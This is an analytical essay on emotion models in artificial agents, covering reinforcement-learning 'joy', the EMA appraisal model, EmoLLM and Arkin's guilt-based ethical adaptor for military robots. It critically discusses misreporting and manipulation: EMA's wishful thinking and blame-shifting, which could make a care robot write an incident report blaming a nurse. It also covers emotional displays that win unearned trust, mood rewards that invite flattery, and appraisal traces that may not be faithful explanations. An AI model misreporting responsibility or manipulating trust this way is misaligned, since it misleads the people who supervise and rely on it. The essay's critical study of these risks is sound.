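# Do engineered emotion models make artificial agents safer or only more persuasive?

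## What an emotion model is, and what would count as safer or more persuasive

An emotion model is a part of an artificial agent that computes or represents emotion-like states and uses them to choose actions, to shape what the agent shows, or both. The agent, which may be a robot, an on-screen character or a chat program, takes in information about its situation and acts on it. One of the earliest emotion models dates from 1982, when the computer scientist Stevo Bozinovski treated an emotion as a number, the total reward an agent could expect from a given action in a given situation (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, 2017).

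Emotion models belong to affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard named in the 1990s. Much of that field aims instead to recognise what a human user feels. A call-centre program that detects an angry caller and passes the call to a human, for example, has no emotion model. Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*, classified 32% of 298 studies as recognising emotion, 30% as expressing it and 25% as giving the agent an emotional state of its own that affects how it reasons and decides.

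Zall and colleagues expect emotional abilities to win an agent more trust, engagement and satisfaction from its users, and they count this as a benefit. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews critics who fear that users will mistake a simulation for a relationship, and that machines' emotional cues will steer people's values and decisions without their noticing. The two camps partly agree about how emotional machines affect people but disagree about whether the effect is good, and settling that disagreement requires more precise terms than "emotion" and "trust".

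### Control and display

Arbib and Fellous (2004), in *Emotions*, distinguished two functions of emotion in animals that robots might share. Emotion organises behaviour internally, by affecting attention, learning and the choice of action, and it communicates to others. An emotional state has a control role when it changes the agent's own decisions, and a display role when the state, or only the appearance of one, changes what the user sees or hears.

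A robot vacuum cleaner could keep a number labelled "frustration" that rises each time it bumps into the same chair and falls on open floor. When the number reaches a set level, the vacuum leaves the corner and cleans elsewhere. The owner notices only that it never stays stuck for long, so this is control without display. Moerland and colleagues describe two robot projects in which high frustration, computed from collisions or from lack of progress, similarly switches the robot to another behaviour. If the vacuum instead had no such number but lit up a sad face whenever its wheels jammed, the face might change how the owner feels about the machine, but not what the machine does next. This is display without control. A third vacuum could have both the number and a face connected to it, so that the same state makes it leave the corner and shows the owner that it is about to leave.

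Not everyone would count all three as emotion models. Li and colleagues reserve the term "artificial emotion" for states that engineers build into an agent's internal representations and decisions, which excludes the face on its own. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, is stricter and requires that the agent's unmet needs and its memory of similar past situations together produce the state that biases its choices. Simply naming a variable "fear" is not enough, and the vacuum's bump counter would probably fail that test. The wide definition is still the useful one for judging persuasion, because the owner responds to the sad face whether or not an internal state produces it.

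### Where the states come from

The oldest method is to write rules. Many psychologists hold that emotions come from appraisal, the judgement of an event against one's goals. A programmer can represent that judgement with appraisal variables, which record how desirable, likely and controllable the event is and who caused it. The program computes a value for each variable and looks up the emotion that matches the pattern. A loss that is likely but not yet certain produces fear. Harm to one's goals produces anger if another actor is responsible and one has some power over the situation. EMA, an appraisal model that keeps revising its judgements as events unfold, works this way. Explicit rules also govern the guilt variable that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed to restrain a military robot. Anyone can inspect such rules, but somebody must work out in advance how events bear on the agent's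 goals.

Reinforcement learning supplies emotional states more cheaply. A reinforcement-learning program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow in the long run from action a in situation s. After each step it computes how far things turned out better or worse than it had estimated:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that the estimate was 5, the step brings no immediate reward, the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 8, and γ is 0.9. Then δ is 0 + 7.2 − 5, or 2.2. Several teams call a positive δ joy and a negative one distress. The program already needs δ for learning, so the engineer adds only the name and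 perhaps a face. But two machines with the same frightened face may be in quite different states, because teams use the names differently. In the 52 papers that Moerland and colleagues surveyed, "fear" stands for collisions in one robot, for the worst value on record for a place in another, and for a drop in value that a third agent finds by simulating the future.

Nobody has to design emotional states into large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of human writing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents emotions should predict better. Developers then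 train the model to write the part of a helpful assistant, and it fills out that part using what it learned about people. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts, called emotion vectors, and showed that altering them changes what the model does.

Researchers often place emotions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or calm it is. Fear is unpleasant and intense, sadness is unpleasant but calmer, and contentment is pleasant and calm. The scheme is crude, since anger and disgust get nearly the same position on both scales, but similar scales can appear without anyone building them in. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main axes along which the emotion vectors differ. Across 45 emotion words, the first axis correlated with human ratings of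 valence at 0.81, and the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

None of this requires the agent to feel anything. In *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) define an artificial agent's emotions as internal states that play a causal role similar to that of emotions in people, and they do not claim that present machines have conscious experience. Arbib and Fellous wrote that there was no criterion for saying that a robot has feelings, and Sofroniew and colleagues decline to infer experience from the representations they found. Borotschnig adds that an agent can use emotion-like control without ever ascribing a feeling to itself. A program can also print "I'm sorry" without having any corresponding internal state.

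### Two meanings of "safer"

Calling an emotional agent safer may mean that its own choices respect human values better. Researchers can test this by putting the agent in the same situations with and without its emotion model and counting the harm done or the rules broken. Better performance alone does not show that the agent is safer. Moerland and colleagues found many experiments in which emotional agents earned more reward, learned faster or hit fewer obstacles than ordinary ones, but most took place in small worlds that the researchers had designed themselves, and they found no scenario that another team had reproduced. Hitting fewer obstacles is a modest safety gain, but learning faster makes an agent better at pursuing any goal, including a bad one.

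"Safer" can also mean that users understand the agent and can predict what it will do. The vacuum's owner, seeing the face, knows to move the chair before the machine leaves the corner uncleaned. Li and colleagues say that emotion improves transparency only when users can observe the variables that actually shape the decision, for instance in a log written at the time, and when the outward expression fits the behaviour. The direct test is to ask people what the agent will do next and check their answers. Few of the studies with human participants in the 2017 survey do anything close to this. Participants tended to report on questionnaires that an emotional agent was more convincing, that they felt more connected to it or that it seemed more intelligent, but a robot that seems more intelligent than it is will be harder to predict.

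### Trust, attachment, compliance, manipulation

"More persuasive" covers at least four effects: trust, reliance, attachment and compliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behavior, because an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Attachment is a bond with the agent strong enough that its owner would mind losing it. Compliance means doing what the agent asks.

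Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, against or regardless of their interests. An alarmed face on a car's dashboard that makes a drowsy driver look up at the road is a strong emotional influence, but it points to a real danger and serves the driver. A vacuum that shows a sad face to sell its owner a filter they don't need also produces compliance, but it does so by manipulating the owner.

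People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too heavily on its automated navigation. When it malfunctioned, they did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake when they rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. A design that raises trust regardless of the machine's abilities helps only people who trusted it too little.

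An emotional display can change how much people trust a robot without any such match. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) had 21 people take polystyrene eggs from a humanoid robot in an omelette-making task. One version of the robot was silent and never dropped an egg. A second was silent, dropped an egg and tried again with a different grip. A third also dropped an egg and tried again, but it could talk, and after the drop it played an apology and showed an exaggerated sad expression. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.57 for the faultless robot, 2.00 for the silent one that dropped an egg and 2.66 for the apologetic one. Fifteen of the 21 participants would have given the apologetic robot the job, although the task took about 50% longer with it and its speech recognition caused trouble in at least nine runs.

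The two clumsy robots dropped the same number of eggs, yet people rated the talking one two-thirds of a point higher on trust. If the rating reflects confidence that the next egg will arrive safely, at least one of the two ratings must be inaccurate. But the talking robot may have deserved part of the extra trust. It asked people whether they were ready before it let go and warned them when it was about to try something different, and both habits make a handover safer. It is impossible to say how much of the extra trust it deserved, because of what the experiment left out.

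### The missing robot, and four questions

A non-emotional comparison is an agent with the same function or the same information, but without the emotional form. The study didn't include one. Such a robot would have dropped an egg, kept a blank face and said in a flat voice that it would try another grip. The apologetic robot differed from the silent one in its speech, warnings, questions and sad face all at once, and any of these could have raised its ratings. One participant who preferred the apologetic robot said the voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next". The participant was praising the information, which a flat-voiced robot could also have given.

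The same problem arises for the control role. Moerland and colleagues call a non-emotional baseline a "necessary comparison" for anyone who says that emotion improves learning, and many of the studies they surveyed had one. But in two lines of work the emotional agent also had an estimate of its distance from the goal, which the baseline lacked. That estimate should improve performance whether or not it is called an emotion. For the vacuum, a fair baseline for "frustration" is an ordinary timer that sends the machine elsewhere after a minute in one corner. If the timer works as well, the emotion model has not improved control.

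Readers can therefore use four questions to assess any claim about an emotional agent. Is the emotion connected to the agent's decisions, its display or both? What did the researchers compare it with? Did they measure the agent's choices, the user's understanding, or the user's trust and behaviour? Whose interest did the effect serve?

The answers to these questions are mixed for the omelette robot. The robot's sadness controlled only its face and voice, since the silent clumsy robot made the same second attempt. The researchers compared the talking robot with silent ones. They measured satisfaction, trust and preference and observed people's behaviour, but did not test whether anyone could predict the robot better. Participants gained some peace of mind from the talking, while the sad face mainly helped the robot's reputation. At the end, the talking robot asked each person whether it had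 got the job. One woman told it yes, then chose the faultless silent robot on the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad and underlined "blackmail".

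## Appraisal agents: from EMA to language models that reason about appraisal

The omelette robot's sadness affected only its face and voice. Designers of appraisal agents start instead with the judgement that leads to an emotion. Many took their rules from *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, a 1988 book by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. The book's account, known as OCC, defines 22 emotions as combinations of appraisal variables.

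A program that looks up its emotions in OCC still needs a way to produce the appraisals and a rule for acting on an emotion such as fear. Marsella, Gratch and Petta, in *Computational Models of Emotion*, describe systems that leave the appraisals to a human author. In ALMA, a tool for giving emotions and moods to on-screen characters, the developer must specify, for example, that the character Valerie finds an attack by Sven undesirable. Valerie will then react suitably to that attack, but not to events the developer left out. Other designers prefer other psychologists' theories, and *What Lies Beneath*, a survey of 67 emotion models, catalogues their choices and reasons.

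### How EMA gets from an event to an action

EMA (EMotion and Adaptation) works out the appraisals itself and acts on them. Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella developed it at the University of Southern California and used it to run virtual humans, on-screen characters that people can talk to in stressful social situations.

In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) call the program's running picture of its situation the causal interpretation. It covers past events, the current state and possible future events. It lists each action's preconditions and effects, and links record where one action enables or blocks another. Future outcomes have probabilities, and the states that matter to the agent have utilities, numbers for how good or bad they would be. Planning programs with no emotions use the same components. EMA's joy or fear comes from this explicit plan, rather than from reward estimates as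 in a reinforcement learner.

Detectors then derive the appraisal variables for every relevant fact in the picture at once. These variables are desirability, likelihood, cause, control, whether anything in the picture could have predicted the fact, and whether someone else could change it. A short table maps the resulting pattern to a named emotion.

| Emotion | Pattern of appraisals in EMA |
|---|---|
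| Surprise | unexpected |
| Hope | desirable, not yet certain |
| Joy | desirable and certain |
| Fear | undesirable, not yet certain |
| Sadness | undesirable and certain |
| Anger | undesirable, caused by someone else, and the agent has some control |
| Guilt | undesirable for someone else, and caused by the agent |

For a threat, EMA calculates intensity by multiplying the probability of the harm by the utility at stake. It also combines all the agent's current emotions into a mood, a set of numbers between 0 and 1. It then adds the mood's value for fear to each individual fear and its value for hope to each individual hope. The fact with the highest total, among those the program has just been working on, determines what the agent does next. The emotion's name helps select a facial expression, but the appraisal values determine the response.

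Psychologists call that response coping. If an EMA agent has some control over a bad outcome, it makes a plan, looks for more information or asks someone for help. If it has little control but the situation may change by itself, the agent waits. If neither is true, it changes its own beliefs, wishes or intentions.

Marsella and Gratch illustrate the cycle with a pigeon that flew in through a window while they were filming two actors. Within 2.6 seconds, one actor, who was holding an umbrella, looked startled, backed away, raised the umbrella to strike, then covered her mouth and moved to help the bird. In the EMA version, the unexpected noise surprises the agent, which looks for the source. It sees the bird, infers a possible attack and has no room to defend itself, so it appraises the injury as undesirable, uncertain and hard to control. This appraisal produces fear, and the agent backs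 away. It then has room to swing the umbrella, which gives it some control and turns the fear into anger. When the bird becomes tangled in the other actor's hair, EMA incorrectly predicts anger, whereas the real actor showed something closer to sympathy.

### A wet floor

In an invented example with invented numbers, a care robot sees water on the kitchen floor and a resident on her way to make tea. The robot's designers have given a fall a utility of −80 on a scale that runs down to −100. The robot estimates the probability of a fall at 0.25. A fall is undesirable and not yet certain, so the emotion is fear, with an intensity of 80 × 0.25 = 20, or 0.20 as a fraction of the maximum.

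The robot estimates that mopping would cut the probability to 0.05. Control is therefore high, so the robot uses EMA to plan how to mop the floor. It fetches the mop from the cupboard, mops, and appraises the floor again. The fear is now 80 × 0.05 = 4.

An ordinary planner with the same utilities and probabilities would also have compared an expected loss of 20 with one of 4 and fetched the mop. Such a planner is the natural non-emotional baseline, but Marsella and Gratch compare EMA with rival theories of appraisal instead. In this case, EMA mainly adds a rule for attention. If a welcome visitor may be at the door, the robot might have a hope of 0.20, equal to its fear about the wet floor. After a bad morning, its mood might contain 0.3 of fear and 0.1 of hope. With mood added, the wet floor scores 0.5 and the door 0.3, so the robot mops first. After a good morning, the mood numbers could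 be reversed, and the robot would go to the door while the resident walked into the kitchen. Human moods also affect unrelated judgments. Marsella and Gratch cite research in which sad music made hills look steeper, and they built mood into EMA to reproduce such effects.

### When realism works against safety

Suppose that the mop is missing, nobody else is in the flat and the robot has no way to warn the resident. The robot has little control, so EMA selects strategies that change the agent's mental state but leave the floor wet. Wishful thinking lowers the probability that the agent assigns to a bad outcome. If that probability drops from 0.25 to 0.05, fear decreases from 20 to 4, as it would if the robot had mopped. Distancing makes the agent care less about what is under threat, so changing the utility of a fall from −80 to −16 also reduces fear to 4. The robot may also stop monitoring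 the floor.

EMA can also shift blame. Suppose the robot spilled the water and the resident has fallen. The robot caused harm to someone else, so the emotion is guilt. EMA gives priority to making amends if the robot can do something useful. Otherwise, it gives priority to shifting responsibility to another party with some causal connection to the event, such as the nurse who overfilled the jug. That shift removes the guilt and leaves only sadness. If the robot then wrote an incident report from its revised beliefs, the report would name the nurse as responsible.

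People do all of this, and a virtual human for training staff to deal with stressed patients should too. Marsella and colleagues mention an argument that such biases have social uses, as when a parent defends a child against strong evidence of guilt and so avoids the harm a betrayal would do. But a care robot with these biases is dangerous, and EMA's order of preference increases the danger because the agent distorts its beliefs mainly about threats it cannot remove. Those are the threats a human supervisor most needs to hear about.

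The fault is easy to avoid, because appraisal and coping are separate parts. Marsella and colleagues argue that researchers can mix, replace or leave out such parts. An engineer could therefore keep the appraisals and planning but remove wishful thinking and blame-shifting, which would make the robot safer in the kitchen, though less accurate as a model of a person.

### What researchers tested

Gratch and Marsella mostly tested whether EMA matches people. *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans* (2004) reports that the model "did quite well" and identifies where it needed work. A year later, in *Evaluating a Computational Model of Emotion*, they compared its behaviour with human answers on a standard clinical instrument for emotion and coping. Based on the results, they changed a rule so that anger requires some control over the situation.

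Appraisal models differ on how to calculate an emotion's intensity. For hope and fear, EMA multiplies probability and utility, while FLAME, an OCC-based model for characters in interactive stories, adds them. The difference matters for a robot that has to rank dangers. With utility scaled from 0 to 1, addition would give the wet floor a fear of 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05, and a fall with a one-in-a-hundred chance 0.80 + 0.01 = 0.81, nearly as much. Multiplication gives 0.20 and 0.008. Gratch, Marsella and two colleagues had people play the board game Battleship, manipulated who was winning, and asked the players about their emotions during the game. Marsella and colleagues report that multiplication fitted the answers best, especially for hope and fear.

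Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2021), in *Computational Emotion Models*, reviewed two decades of work and found no general method for turning appraisal variables into emotional intensities, so developers devise their own. No appraisal model in their review had all the features they looked for. When a robot says it is "very worried", the "very" may therefore come from a formula its programmer made up.

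Builders of characters for games and teaching care less about whether a character's emotions match human ones than about how the character affects people. In FearNot!, a program about school bullying, João Dias and Ana Paiva adapted EMA to characters meant to arouse children's empathy. The program's architecture became known as FAtiMA. Marsella and colleagues note that a character meant to engage or influence people may not need a faithful emotion model, and that fidelity may even be undesirable. They cite studies in which people were more polite to lifelike characters, felt more empathy for them and trusted their recommendations more. People also infer from a character's face what it wants and how it judges a situation.

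None of these tests put an agent in a situation where its choices could cause harm and compared the harm with and without the emotion model. In the closest work, Mao and Gratch built a model that assigns blame based on intention, foreknowledge and coercion, and compared its judgments with people's. Agreeing with people about blame is useful for a machine that must respect human values, but it is not evidence that the machine behaves any better.

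### Building appraisal into a language model

Marsella and Gratch had to encode eight facts and seven actions to reproduce a 2.6-second episode involving a pigeon, along with a special rule so that the agent would suspect an attack. A language model can interpret a situation that nobody has encoded. In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to do so in appraisal steps. EMA appraises events mainly for the agent itself, but EmoLLM appraises them for the user and uses the result to choose a reply.

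In Zhang and colleagues' Appraisal Reasoning Graph, the model can write a short five-part trace before replying. It records the facts of the conversation and what the user needs. From these it derives an appraisal, such as high pressure and little ability to cope, and from the appraisal an emotion, such as anxiety. It then uses all four parts to choose a strategy for the reply.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from emotional-support conversations annotated with appraisals, and then imitated traces and replies written by a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. In the second it practised on simulated users in conversations of up to eight turns. GPT-5-mini played the user and also judged the replies. The total reward for a conversation was

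R = Σ (a·C + b·A + c·P − d·O) + e·E

The sum runs over the turns, and a to e are weights. C is a score for factual and logical reliability, and A is a score for the quality of the trace. For P, the model takes the user's role and predicts how the reply will change the user's needs, appraisals and emotions, and the judge scores how plausible the prediction is. O is a penalty for overthinking, such as writing a trace to answer a simple question. E is the improvement in the user's predicted emotional state from the start of the conversation to the end. At each turn the model produced four candidate replies, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

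E alone would encourage flattery, since falsely assuring the resident that the floor is dry also improves their mood. C is meant to penalize such replies, and the factual-accuracy figures below suggest that it was needed.

| Type of conversation | Emotional resolution reached: original model → EmoLLM | Empathy rating out of 5: original model → EmoLLM | Factual accuracy: original model → after stage one → EmoLLM |
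|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 88.7% → 92.1% | 3.84 → 4.92 | 73.4% → 72.3% → 80.3% |
| Technical help | 77.6% → 83.2% | 3.41 → 3.71 | 94.4% → 87.5% → 95.4% |
| Medical questions | 89.2% → 95.3% | 3.57 → 4.59 | 87.5% → 76.1% → 91.9% |
| Academic peer review | 83.4% → 96.2% | 3.83 → 3.95 | 83.8% → 78.9% → 86.7% |

Learning to write appraisals lowered the model's accuracy on medical questions by 11 points. The loss disappeared only in the second stage, which rewarded accuracy directly, so the final gain is weak evidence that appraisal makes a model more truthful.

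Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the graph. It reached a resolution in 86.4% of emotional-support conversations, slightly less often than the original model, yet its empathy rating rose to 4.57, about two thirds of the full system's gain. A model can evidently learn to sound much more empathetic without resolving more of its users' problems. In technical help and peer review, the version without the graph got lower empathy ratings than the original model, so the graph contributed something. It is unclear whether the graph's emotional part contributed, because the researchers tested no version that wrote an equally careful trace of facts, needs and plans without the appraisal and emotion.

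Nearly all these scores come from language models judging conversations with a simulated user, and the tests used the same simulator as the training. In the one human check, a small blinded comparison within the project, EmoLLM's average rank among three systems was about 1.5, against 2.5 for the original model. That result is encouraging about conversation quality, but it doesn't measure whether a real person came away better off. Zhang and colleagues warn of over-trust and unintended emotional influence.

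### Appraisals or emotion labels?

A model can name the right emotion without appraising the situation, for example by associating the word "funeral" with sadness. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, looked for such shortcuts using stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Four small models chose the emotion predicted by appraisal theory 52 to 58% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among six emotions. Some rated anger highly whenever a story mentioned unfairness, regardless of the game's outcome, and who was responsible had little effect on the ratings.

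Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on real events in *CAREBench*. They collected 1,000 short accounts of emotional experiences from people who also explained in their own words how they had judged the event, rated it on 22 appraisal questions and named their emotions. For half of the accounts, five strangers answered the same questions from the text alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the writers' negative emotions better than the strangers did, scoring 0.64 against 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions. It did worse than the strangers on positive emotions, scoring 0.49 against 0.62.

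All six models predicted the appraisal ratings better when Sun and colleagues gave them the writer's own explanation. When the models used explanations they had written themselves, most became worse at predicting the ratings, and all six became worse at naming negative emotions. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.63 to about 0.53. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations tended towards exaggerated emotional language, which may have caused errors in the next step. Asking a model to reason about appraisal before it answers can therefore make it worse at identifying how people appraise events and what they feel.

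The researchers also took events that a writer and a stranger had judged in opposite ways, for example on how much control the writer had, and replaced the writer's explanation with the stranger's. They then checked whether each model's ratings moved as the human ratings did. The ratings from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 generally did. Llama 3.1 responded more weakly, although it had beaten the strangers at naming negative emotions. EmoLLaMA, a model trained specially on emotional text, hardly responded. Accuracy with emotion labels is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses appraisals, though the stronger general models do seem to use appraisals that someone else supplies.

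Even then, they separate emotions more sharply than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* (Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes CoRE, a set of 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. People and eight language models imagined each scenario and its emotion, then rated it on 17 appraisal dimensions such as pleasantness and effort. The broad layout of the ratings was similar, but the models' ratings for different scenarios of the same emotion, such as guilt, were closer together than people's, and their ratings for different emotions were further apart. A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 on the human data and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models'. Some of the human spread comes from disagreement between raters, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for noise in the human data.

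The newest models in the comparison had the sharpest categories. Removing the emotion word from the prompt made the categories less sharp, but they were still sharper than people's. If a user feels guilty in an unusual way, such a model may give advice suited to typical guilt instead.

### Does a written appraisal explain the answer?

EMA's appraisal explains its action because the program chooses actions only through appraisal. If an engineer overwrote "controllable" with "uncontrollable" in the care robot's memory, the robot would no longer plan to fetch the mop. A language model's reply depends on the conversation as well as the trace, and the model's internal activity may favour a comforting reply before the word "anxiety" appears. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the traces as scaffolds for the task "rather than guaranteed faithful explanations" of the model's decisions.

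The models in CoRE were at least consistent. When asked which dimensions best separate two emotions, they gave rankings that correlated at up to 0.55 with the dimensions that separated those emotions in their own ratings, compared with 0.06 for people. But the rankings and ratings may both come from the same textbook idea of guilt, and neither necessarily affects what the model tells a guilty user.

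The swapping method from CAREBench would give a better test. In one of EmoLLM's example conversations, a user with a deadline tomorrow feels like shutting down. The trace records that the user sees little ability to cope, and the strategy is to calm the user first and then suggest one small step. A researcher could change "little" to "ample" and let the model continue. The appraisal would be part of the cause of the reply if the model then produced a full checklist for the evening. If it produced the same soothing paragraph, the trace would not be shaping the reply, and a user who trusted the model more after reading it would be mistaken. Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

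EmoLLM may produce no trace to edit on many turns. It was trained to skip the trace when a question is simple, and its output is only 20 to 23 tokens (word fragments) longer per turn than the original model's, which leaves little room for a five-part appraisal every time.

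## Guilt as a restraint: Arkin's ethical adaptor

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave his military robot a form of guilt that can only increase during a mission. As the guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons. It cannot get rid of the guilt as an EMA agent that has hurt someone can, by deciding that somebody else was responsible.

Arkin hypothesizes that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers, and the US Army Research Office paid for research to test this. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe two components built for that purpose. The ethical governor checks each attack before the robot carries it out. The ethical adaptor, the only one of the two that contains an emotion model, reacts when an attack has done more harm than the robot predicted. Arkin and Patrick Ulam first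 described the adaptor in 2009.

### A check before the shot

The governor takes its name from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the program that proposes actions and the hardware that performs them. It holds a list of prohibitions, drawn mostly from the laws of war, and a list of obligations from the mission's rules of engagement. It blocks any attack that would break a prohibition, and any attack that no obligation requires. If an attack passes both tests, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every combination would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the target's military importance, the robot does not fire.

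In one simulation, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The drone's control program attacks any enemy it identifies, so it orders an attack. The governor detects that the target is close to a cemetery, a protected cultural site, so it blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.

When the governor allows a strike, it relies on an estimate of the damage. The adaptor is for cases where that estimate is wrong.

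### Adding up the guilt

The adaptor keeps a single number, called guilt, which rises when operators or other friendly personnel criticise what the robot did, or when the robot's own check after a strike shows more harm than it had estimated. For that check, the robot uses the information available from its sensors, troops on the ground and other intelligence to compare the actual damage *d* of each type with its earlier estimate *d̂*. Guilt rises if *d* − *d̂* is greater than a set tolerance. If the tolerance for civilian casualties is zero, even one more casualty than estimated raises guilt.

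The amount comes from a formula that Arkin and colleagues adapted from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

Here β is the guilt-inducing power of what happened. The adaptor calculates it as a weighted sum of four counts, with an adjustment from the operator. The designers set the threshold θ for each robot at the start of the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the mission becomes more important.

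| What the robot counts | Weight in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, which is lower for more destructive classes. When the running total of guilt passes a limit, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission. When the total reaches its maximum, the adaptor switches off every weapon, though the robot can still fly reconnaissance.

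### Two strikes

In the simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it may attack. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The maximum guilt is 100, and the mission is of medium importance, which makes a equal to 0.75. The helicopter drops a bomb on an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects heavy damage to a civilian building nearby. Arkin and colleagues count each misjudgement as one unit and leave θ and the operator's adjustment out of the sum:

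0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

Guilt is now above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter flies on to the second zone and fires a missile at another target. The strike again causes more civilian casualties than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables the remaining weapons. Only an after-action review or an operator's override can restore them. An operator who overrides the adaptor must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

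A machine that has twice misjudged the effects of its attacks therefore stops shooting even if no one notices the pattern. Arkin and colleagues call this "better than not having provided such a mechanism at all", which is a fair defence. But the civilians in the second zone were harmed after the adaptor had already reacted. A rule that disarmed the helicopter after the first unexpected civilian death would have spared them. It is also unclear whether losing the bombs reduced the harm, because Arkin and colleagues give no casualty figures for the same mission with the adaptor switched off. A missile does less damage than a large bomb, but if the helicopter failed to detect civilians, it can make the same mistake with a smaller weapon.

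Arkin and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose the weights and other values arbitrarily. The technology writer Paul Hyman looked into whether the US Defense Department meant to use Arkin's architecture but found no clear answer. Arkin said researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in such projects.

### What raises the number, and what lowers it

Even with better weights, the adaptor would respond more to surprise than to death. The two deaths themselves contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. If the helicopter had correctly predicted them and the governor had approved the strike as proportionate, the helicopter's self-assessment would have added no guilt. Arkin and colleagues intend this, because they reserve guilt for unintended effects and leave expected deaths to the governor. But a robot could then keep killing civilians, as long as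 the deaths stayed within its estimates, and accrue guilt only if a human criticised it.

For the adaptor to work, the robot must also find out what harm it did. In the simulation, ground troops discovered the bodies. If they hadn't, the helicopter would have added only 18.75 points of guilt, for the damaged building, and might have kept its bombs.

The factor a is harder to justify. Arkin and colleagues set it at 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same bombing adds 77, 57.75 or 38.5 points. Two such errors disarm the robot on a mission of low or medium importance, and three on a mission of high importance. Importance also raises the number of civilian casualties the robot may cause before the weight of 50 applies, so it reduces guilt in two ways. Although the laws of war permit more incidental harm when the military gain is greater, the adaptor is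 meant to catch errors of prediction, and a robot does not predict more accurately on a more important mission.

### Would penalty points do the same job?

If an engineer renamed the guilt variable "penalty points", the helicopter would lose the same weapons at the same moments. Nobody needs to test it against a non-emotional version, because the two programs would be identical except for that name. Arkin and colleagues note that the robot has no inner sense of guilt. The matter is less simple for the "desperate" and "calm" vectors inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which no engineer wrote as counters.

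Guilt did supply ideas for the design. People feel guilty about harm to others that they did not intend. The feeling can outlast the event, other people's blame can bring it on, and it can make them act differently afterwards. The adaptor has a counterpart to each of these features. An engineer who thought only about rules might have built only the governor.

The psychology lends less support to the numbers. Smits and De Boeck's formula gives the probability P that a person will feel guilty in a given situation:

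ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(β − θ)

Arkin and colleagues dropped the original formula's left-hand side and read the right-hand side as an amount of guilt. Even if the original formula describes people accurately, it does not determine how many points of guilt a robot should get for a ruined building. In the original, *a* is a weight for the situation, and the robot's designers chose to link it to military importance.

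The adaptor also leaves out what Arkin and colleagues value most in guilt. In their account, a person who feels guilt condemns a particular act and has the chance to do better, whereas a person who feels shame condemns their whole self. The adaptor adds the guilt from every act into one total, so it does not record what went wrong, and it never corrects the faulty damage estimate. The design includes a stage of reflection after the mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but the team had not built it. Without that stage, the robot loses the use of its weapons but does not learn to do better, which is closer to their description of shame.

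Their treatment of compassion further weakens the case that the robot's guilt is an emotion. They had no good model of compassion to build in, so they argue that a robot already shows compassion if it strictly obeys the laws of war, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. By the same reasoning, a robot that obeys a rule about its own errors already shows guilt.

The name "guilt" could still affect people. A commander who hears that a drone has "guilt" may trust its restraint more than one who hears that it counts points. That would be a persuasive effect without making the drone safer, and Arkin and colleagues did not test for it.

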